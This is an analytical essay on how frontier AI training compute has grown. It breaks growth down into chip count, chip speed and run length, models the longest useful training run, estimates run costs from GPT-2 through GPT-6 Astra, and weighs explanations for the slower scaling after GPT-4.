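Once a training run fills the largest available cluster, it can grow in only three ways, apart from small gains in utilisation. The developer can use more chips, use faster chips or train for longer. In a breakdown of the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor grew:

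| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | about 27% |

Multiplying the rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year. This is lower than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for each factor cover different models. Among models with data for all three factors, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation also seems to have risen slightly, by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

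If training compute grows 3.6 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years. It would come from 6.5 times as many chips, each 3.4 times as fast, running 4.5 times as long.

The GPT models can be split up in the same way, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many GPUs it used for GPT-3. The table therefore gives two versions of the steps before and after GPT-3, one assuming 10,000 GPUs and one assuming 2,000. Chip speeds are peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

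| Step | Number of chips | Speed of each chip | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, if GPT-3 used 10,000 GPUs | 78 times | 1.1 times | 0.9–2 times |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, if GPT-3 used 2,000 GPUs | 16 times | 1.1 times | 4–11 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, if GPT-3 used 10,000 GPUs | 2.5 times | 2.6 times | 6–17 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, if GPT-3 used 2,000 GPUs | 12.5 times | 2.6 times | 1.2–3 times |
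| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 1.6–4 times | 3.2 times | 0.9–1.8 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 8 times | 0.9–1.3 times |

OpenAI got nearly all of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by using more chips, running them for longer, or both. The V100 GPUs used for GPT-3 were only slightly faster than the TPU chips used for GPT-2.

By GPT-4, OpenAI had used up most of what it could gain from longer training runs. GPT-2 took about a week to train and GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, so runs became 13 to 14 times longer between the two. GPT-4.5 and Astra probably took three to six months, not much longer than GPT-4, so almost all of the growth in compute since GPT-4 has had to come from the chips.

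This accounts for much of the slow growth from GPT-4 to Astra. Four times as many chips, each eight times as fast, provide 32 times as much computing power. Spread over the 47 months between the ends of training, that increase works out to 2.4 times a year, the same as Epoch AI's growth rates for the number and speed of chips multiplied together. OpenAI's clusters therefore grew at about the expected rate, but its runs stopped getting longer. At 2.4 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than five years.

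Using 8-bit arithmetic would increase compute by up to another factor of two. But as with longer training, developers can make this gain only a few times, because each shorter format leaves less precision to cut.

### Why a run cannot last for years

A developer could in principle get a hundred times more compute by training for 25 years instead of three months, but the model would be out of date long before it was finished. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can usefully last.

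They imagine a developer who has a fixed budget and wants a finished model by a deadline T. The developer buys hardware at time S and trains until T. Starting later leaves less time for training, but the same money buys better chips. If the compute that a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate g, the total by the deadline is

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computing speed that a dollar buys at the start. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

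T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run depends only on the rate of improvement, g. For hardware, Sevilla and colleagues use g = 0.281, which corresponds to a doubling every two and a half years, and get a best length of 3.6 years. A longer run would do worse than one that started later on better chips.

A developer also gains from waiting to start a run if better algorithms are raising the value of each FLOP or if its budget is growing. The rates of these improvements add to g, so the best run becomes shorter.

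| What improves while the developer waits | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, if the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row is longer because a developer who can add chips partway through doesn't have to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget. But the developer usually has to choose a training method at the beginning, so better algorithms are still a reason to wait.

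In the interview with Filan, Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of human DNA. As he recalled it, a project that started years later with better technology overtook the original one.

The model has some weak points. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision research, and they suspect the true rate is higher, which would shorten the best run. The model also applies poorly to a company that rents a small part of a cloud provider's chips, since it could wait and then train very briefly on many more of them. Real developers also don't have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so whichever one comes closest to the best length will have the largest model in any given quarter.

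Practical problems shorten runs further. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, failures prevented the run from continuing for more than a day or two at a time.

Epoch AI later updated the calculation, using yearly growth factors of 3 for algorithmic progress and 1.35 for hardware progress, and got a limit of about nine months. Training runs for the largest language models had been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, total compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

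Under this limit, OpenAI can gain little compute by training for longer. Extending a run like GPT-4's from 95 days to nine months would multiply its compute by less than three, far short of a hundredfold step.

### What each run cost

When runs can't get much longer, the developer has to pay for more and better chips. In Filan's interview, Sevilla said that willingness to spend more was the most important factor in compute growth. The computing power a dollar buys had improved by only about 35% a year over the previous decade, while training compute grew about fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware explains about a fifth of that growth. Longer runs and shorter number formats explain some of the rest, but most of it came from higher spending.

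| Model | Approximate cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $43,000–$100,000 | Two estimates by Karpathy |
| GPT-3 | $2 million | Wear on hardware, worked out from the cost of development |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Wear on hardware, plus energy |
| GPT-4.5 | $200 million to just under $500 million | Epoch AI's round figures |
| GPT-6 Astra | $500 million to $1 billion | Infobae's rental prices |

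Karpathy's lower figure for GPT-2 is the price of renting 32 TPU boards for a week. His $100,000 figure is an earlier estimate that Sevilla quotes.

The GPT-4 figure comes from Cottier and colleagues, who count the value the chips lost during the run. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, so a three-month run uses up only a small part of the purchase price. Buying all the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much as the run.

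Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware costs over GPT-3's whole development were $4 million. Dividing this by 2.2, the middle of their range for the ratio of development compute to final-run compute, gives about $2 million for the final run. The same calculation for GPT-4, starting from their estimate of $90 million for development, gives $41 million, which is close to their direct estimate for the final run.

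These costs were not all calculated the same way. The Astra estimate uses rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found give figures about twice as high on average. By that method, GPT-4 would cost around $80 million. The figures in the last two rows are also much less certain than the one for GPT-4.

OpenAI could pay for the first hundredfold step with a few million dollars. The next step, a 67-fold increase in compute, cost tens of millions. Spending rose only about 22-fold because each dollar bought about three times as many FLOP.

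A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have cost about $4 billion to train on GPT-4's hardware, and the hardware itself would have cost $80 billion. On newer Blackwell GPUs, at Infobae's prices, the same run would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 270,000 of these GPUs, which would cost about $21 billion at the Abilene site's cost per GPU.

Another hundredfold step from Astra would be far harder to pay for. At the same prices, a 90-day run would cost $54–76 billion and need 10 million GPUs, and the chips and buildings would cost about $780 billion. If hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, waiting three years would cut the cost of the run to $22–31 billion and the cost of the site to about $320 billion. In 2025, according to Transformer, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres, and Alphabet planned $85 billion of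 capital spending in total.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would have grown to about $840 million by Astra's release. Halving Infobae's range to allow for rental prices gives $250 million to $500 million, so OpenAI's spending on its largest run may have grown more slowly than the trend.

### Was growth after GPT-4 really slow?

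OpenAI released no model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute from 2023 through 2025. One explanation is that growth had not slowed. People were used to the pace from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and some expected a GPT-5 before the end of 2023, when growth at the usual rate would have produced a model only about three times the size of GPT-4.

If this is right, the largest training runs should have kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, and the first model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute should have been released between January and July 2026. Other companies' runs provide a test, because several of those companies exceeded GPT-4's training compute before OpenAI did. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for their models.

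| Model | Developer | Release | Compute compared with GPT-4 | Expected at 4–5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 2.4 times | 3 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 1.8 times | 7–9 times |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 22 times | 14–22 times |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 10–15 times | 15–23 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 37–74 times | 120–270 times |

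For almost two years after GPT-4, the largest known training runs were below the trend. xAI's Grok-3 then returned to it, bringing growth since GPT-4 to 5 times a year. GPT-4.5 came out ten days later and was slightly below the expected range. So up to early 2025, the long wait was mostly ordinary growth that looked slow compared with the first jump.

The hardware evidence supports a training compute figure for GPT-4.5 about four times higher than the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's figure, which is based on benchmark scores, is about three times GPT-4's and would put GPT-4.5 far below the trend.

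After early 2025, the trend no longer describes OpenAI's models well. Astra used 2 to 7 times less compute than growth at the usual rate would give. The gap would close only under generous assumptions, such as 8-bit arithmetic throughout and a figure for GPT-4 near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. xAI may have kept closer to the trend. Transformer mentions a claim that xAI used 10²⁷ FLOP for one training run, but calls the claim dubious because other estimates are nearer 10²⁶.

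### Limits on chips, buildings and money

Another explanation is that OpenAI wanted to do a much larger run but could not. If so, the size of the largest runs should follow the size of the largest clusters, and no company should get far ahead of the trend, however much it wants to.

The record supports most of this. In December 2025 Lee calculated that the largest data centre at the time, a Microsoft site in Atlanta, could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Even with the whole site, a company could not have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in that time, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double this capacity by the end of 2026. By these estimates, a hundredfold run at a single site became possible at about the time expected from the trend.

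The explanation based on the size of training runs and the one based on the supply of machines mostly describe the same thing, because the growth of clusters is a large part of what the compute trend measures.

Josh You of Epoch AI made a similar point, telling Transformer that a hundredfold larger model every two years would require companies to expand their capacity tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have to grow an ambitious fivefold each year. He did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, though Astra may have reached that size a few months earlier if OpenAI used enough 8-bit arithmetic.

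The supply of chips depends on very few companies. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that Nvidia designed about 90% of the GPUs for this kind of work and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of them. The main shortage was in packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, because too few machines could do it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, still names advanced packaging as a bottleneck on AI chip production in 2025, along with high-bandwidth memory. OpenAI could not have quickly removed a shortage like this by spending more money.

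Money was a weaker limit. Final training runs took up such a small share of OpenAI's research budget in 2024 that the company could have afforded one several times more expensive. But a run with a hundred times GPT-4's training compute would have taken more than half of that year's compute spending.

The limits don't explain why OpenAI released only smaller models for two years after GPT-4. Google and Meta both trained models larger than GPT-4 in that time, so there were enough chips for a modest increase. The limits also don't explain GPT-5, which very likely used less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

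### Better uses for the same chips

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI could have trained larger models but expected more from other uses of its chips. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that the decision was a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and running models for users.

If companies were choosing this way, their total compute spending should rise even while their final runs stay small, and companies that build much larger models anyway should gain little from them. Large runs should also return once the alternatives become more expensive.

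OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to almost double in 2025, the year it released the smaller GPT-5. Epoch AI points out that the largest training runs kept growing about 5 times a year after GPT-4, but that the models with the most compute were not necessarily the best. Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks, and Transformer says much the same of Grok 4, which xAI had pretrained on more data than any earlier model. OpenAI returned to large pretraining runs in 2026, after post-training had become much more expensive.

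Experiments probably took a large share of the chips. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a company needs to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. Sevilla told Filan that the trend is smooth for a similar reason. Developers learn how to train large models by increasing the size gradually, and a company that jumps too far risks wasting the whole run. He added that waiting makes each dollar more useful because algorithms and chips keep improving, an effect Filan called a reverse interest rate.

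Post-training can explain only part of the slowdown, because the new reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, when the training of GPT-4.5 was probably just ending. With these methods, OpenAI had a good reason not to train a larger model for GPT-5, but they can't explain the two years before they arrived. Experiments and the cost of serving users better explain that period. OpenAI had already spent a year preparing for GPT-4.5, and it was building cheaper models such as GPT-4o for a fast-growing number of users.

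Astra's shortfall was also only partly a matter of choice. If OpenAI had increased its compute fourfold each year after GPT-4.5 finished training, it would have needed a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Completing that run in 90 days would take about 420,000 Blackwell GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than the Abilene site holds at full size, or 210,000 in 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Abilene had only about 200,000 after its third and fourth buildings opened in late May. OpenAI could have spread the run over several sites, as it did with GPT-4.5, but that would have taken chips away from its users and experiments.

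Demand from users may make that harder in future. According to a May 2026 analysis summarised on *Jaime Sevilla*, Epoch AI's page listing his work, demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. When demand outgrows supply, a company gives up more revenue for each month it reserves its chips for training, even if it has enough of them for a hundredfold run.
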